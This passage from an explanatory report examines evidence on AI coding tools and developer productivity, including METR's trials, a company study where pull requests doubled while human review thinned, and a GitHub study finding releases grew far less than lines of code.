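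The tasks that developers did submit give a rough idea of how much savings vary. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, 12% on tasks where the developers had expected a large benefit, and 25% for the developer who gained most. The tasks that people refuse to do without AI probably have larger savings than the 12% group, though if they were similar, leaving them out would not change the result much.

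Working with several agents at once also makes it harder to say how long a task took. Suppose a developer spends 20 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and does something unrelated during the hour in between. The task took 20 minutes of the developer's attention but 80 minutes from start to finish, and METR found that developers had trouble deciding what to report.

METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much faster. In METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that isn't very important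 and would have taken them days without AI.

Even the lower figures may be too high. In the first trial, developers misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR examined seven of the 349 respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

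### A company that asked for twice as many pull requests

A company can avoid the problem of withheld tasks by recording all its developers' work. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

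In early 2025, an active developer opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own measure, rose by a factor of 2.31.

AI may not have caused all of this. Much like the earlier study of projects that adopted Cursor, this one compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change for colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Its main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came later as the developer used it more.

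That estimate is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and more productive people may use it more. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that engineers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Their active days rose from about 14 to 15 a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. The extra lines may partly reflect wordier code, and nobody measured how useful they were.

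Bug fixes grew fastest. He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied the number of bug fixes by 2.6 and the number of all pull requests by 1.8. The researchers had no access to the company's bug reports, so they could not tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or fixing new ones.

The gain was about 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones it was 12%, which was not statistically significant. This fits METR's first trial, where the projects were ten years old on average and AI did not help. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, so it is hard to separate the effect of age from other causes.

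The company is close to a best case because it didn't limit AI spending and had many new repositories. By April 2026 it was spending $856 a month on Claude Code for each active developer, or about $19 per pull request. At $150 an hour, $856 would buy less than six hours of a developer's time, so the tools were a small expense and code review was the larger one.

### Who reviewed the extra code

The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number because it had more active developers and each produced more. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times what it had been, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

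Reviewers could not keep up, and the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less detailed. The share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and in the rest of the human reviews someone approved the change without comment.

The percentages don't show how much the totals changed. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there would later have been 310, so the table applies the early percentages to 100 and the later ones to 310. The results are approximate because the percentages and volumes may not cover exactly the same months.

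| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra load by approving more without comment.

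Changes that did get a careful human review took longer to merge. Before the increase, about one in ten took more than 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank again in 2026, but only because fewer changes got a careful human review.

After the first human review, AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to reach a decision than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They didn't need more rounds of revision than the others, so the delay probably came from reviewing rather than extra repairs.

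### Why a stable merge rate says little

Over the same period, the merge rate fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and AI-written pull requests were as likely as others to be accepted.

A steady merge rate would be reassuring if reviews had stayed equally strict. The rate depends on both the quality of the submitted code and how strictly people check it, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. Suppose 20 of 100 submitted changes are faulty and reviewers catch half of them. They reject 10 and merge 90, of which 10 are faulty. Later, 30 of 100 changes are faulty, but hurried reviewers catch only a third. The merge rate is still 90%, but 20 of the merged changes are now faulty, twice as many as before.

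Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon afterwards. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. They were doing more work in general, not repairs in particular.

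This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it can't rule out a gradual one, because faults may go unnoticed for longer now that fewer people read the code. The company's data also don't cover service failures or maintainability.

Data from a much larger group of companies look worse. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, followed 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than those gains. These are a vendor's figures, reported second-hand by a review that also describes METR's result for returning developers as essentially unchanged, although it went from 19% slower to 18% faster. Still, the figures include incidents, which the single-company study could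 not measure.

### From lines of code to released software

More merged code is useful only if it reaches people who want it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers to see how much of the extra activity reaches those people. They distinguish three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete tasks alone.

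The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer who had not, using the non-adopter's figures from exactly one year earlier. Figures from the same year could have been misleading because many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. Both developers also had to be active on the matched date, since people often try new tools when they are busy and would look more productive anyway. When the researchers applied the same method to two tools unrelated to AI, they found very small effects.

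Adopting all three generations raised the number of commits by about 180%. Lines of code increased much more, and releases, the packaged versions that users can install, increased much less.

| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three generations (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
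| Releases | 1.3 |

These numbers are averages of each developer's percentage change, so occasional programmers count as much as prolific ones. In the paper's example, one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110. The average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. Total output may therefore have grown much less than the table suggests.

The rows also cover different groups of developers. The last row includes only developers who had made a release before adopting AI, and most had not. For GitHub's autonomous agent, the commit figures cover 57,377 developers, but the release figures cover only 7,335.

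Some of the extra coding that doesn't lead to more releases may still improve the software. A team that publishes a new version every month can put three times as many improvements into each one without releasing more often. But much of the extra coding could be lost before release, because agents may write more lines for the same job, pull requests may wait for review, and developers may start side projects that they never finish.

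Demirer and colleagues favour an explanation based on bottlenecks. At each stage, somebody has to combine the output of the previous stage with further work, such as reviewing, testing or deciding what to release. Their model describes how an increase in one stage's output passes to the next:

gain at the next stage = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the factor by which the earlier stage's output grows, so A = 2 means twice as much code. θ measures how much the next stage depends on that output, and σ measures how easily more code can replace human work. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which means more code is a poor substitute for human work and makes ρ equal to −3.

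If θ is 0.5, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much raises it by 26%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because the people at that stage can't do any more work.

Developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, but the formula assumes that people keep working as before. The company with the doubled target got around the limit another way, by having AI do much of the reviewing, and its number of merged pull requests did double. It is not known whether the company also got twice as much useful software.

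How much people use new software also limits the gains from producing more of it. Demirer and colleagues looked at Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, especially in the App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but the total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, has not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps fail to attract even a modest audience.

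Many of these apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where an agent could save a lot of work without adding any downloads.

### Counting everyone's time

When an agent saves time writing code, people may spend some of that time on other parts of the job. Suppose an expert takes four hours to write a change and a colleague takes half an hour to review it. With an agent, the expert spends only 75 minutes giving instructions and correcting the result. But the colleague needs an hour for the review because there is more code to read, and the change later requires an extra hour of repairs.

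| Invented working times | Without an agent | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Author | 4 hours | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Reviewer | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Extra repairs later | – | 1 hour |
| Total | 4 hours 30 minutes | 3 hours 15 minutes |

The author's time falls by 69%, but the team's total time falls by only 28%. METR's trials would show the larger saving because they timed the author's work, including changes after review, but not the reviewer's work or later repairs.

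An agent's effect on throughput depends on who reviews the code. If the author works 40 hours a week and the reviewer has 5 hours for reviews, they can finish ten changes a week without an agent. With an agent, the author could write many more, but the reviewer could get through only five, so half as many changes would reach users. If the two shared all the work, including repairs, they could finish almost 14 with the agent.

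A team can find out which of these is happening by recording the code author's time, review hours, the time changes spend waiting, and later repairs. METR measured code authors' hours, He and colleagues measured delays and reverts, and Demirer and colleagues counted releases. None of them measured all the working time spent on the same set of changes.
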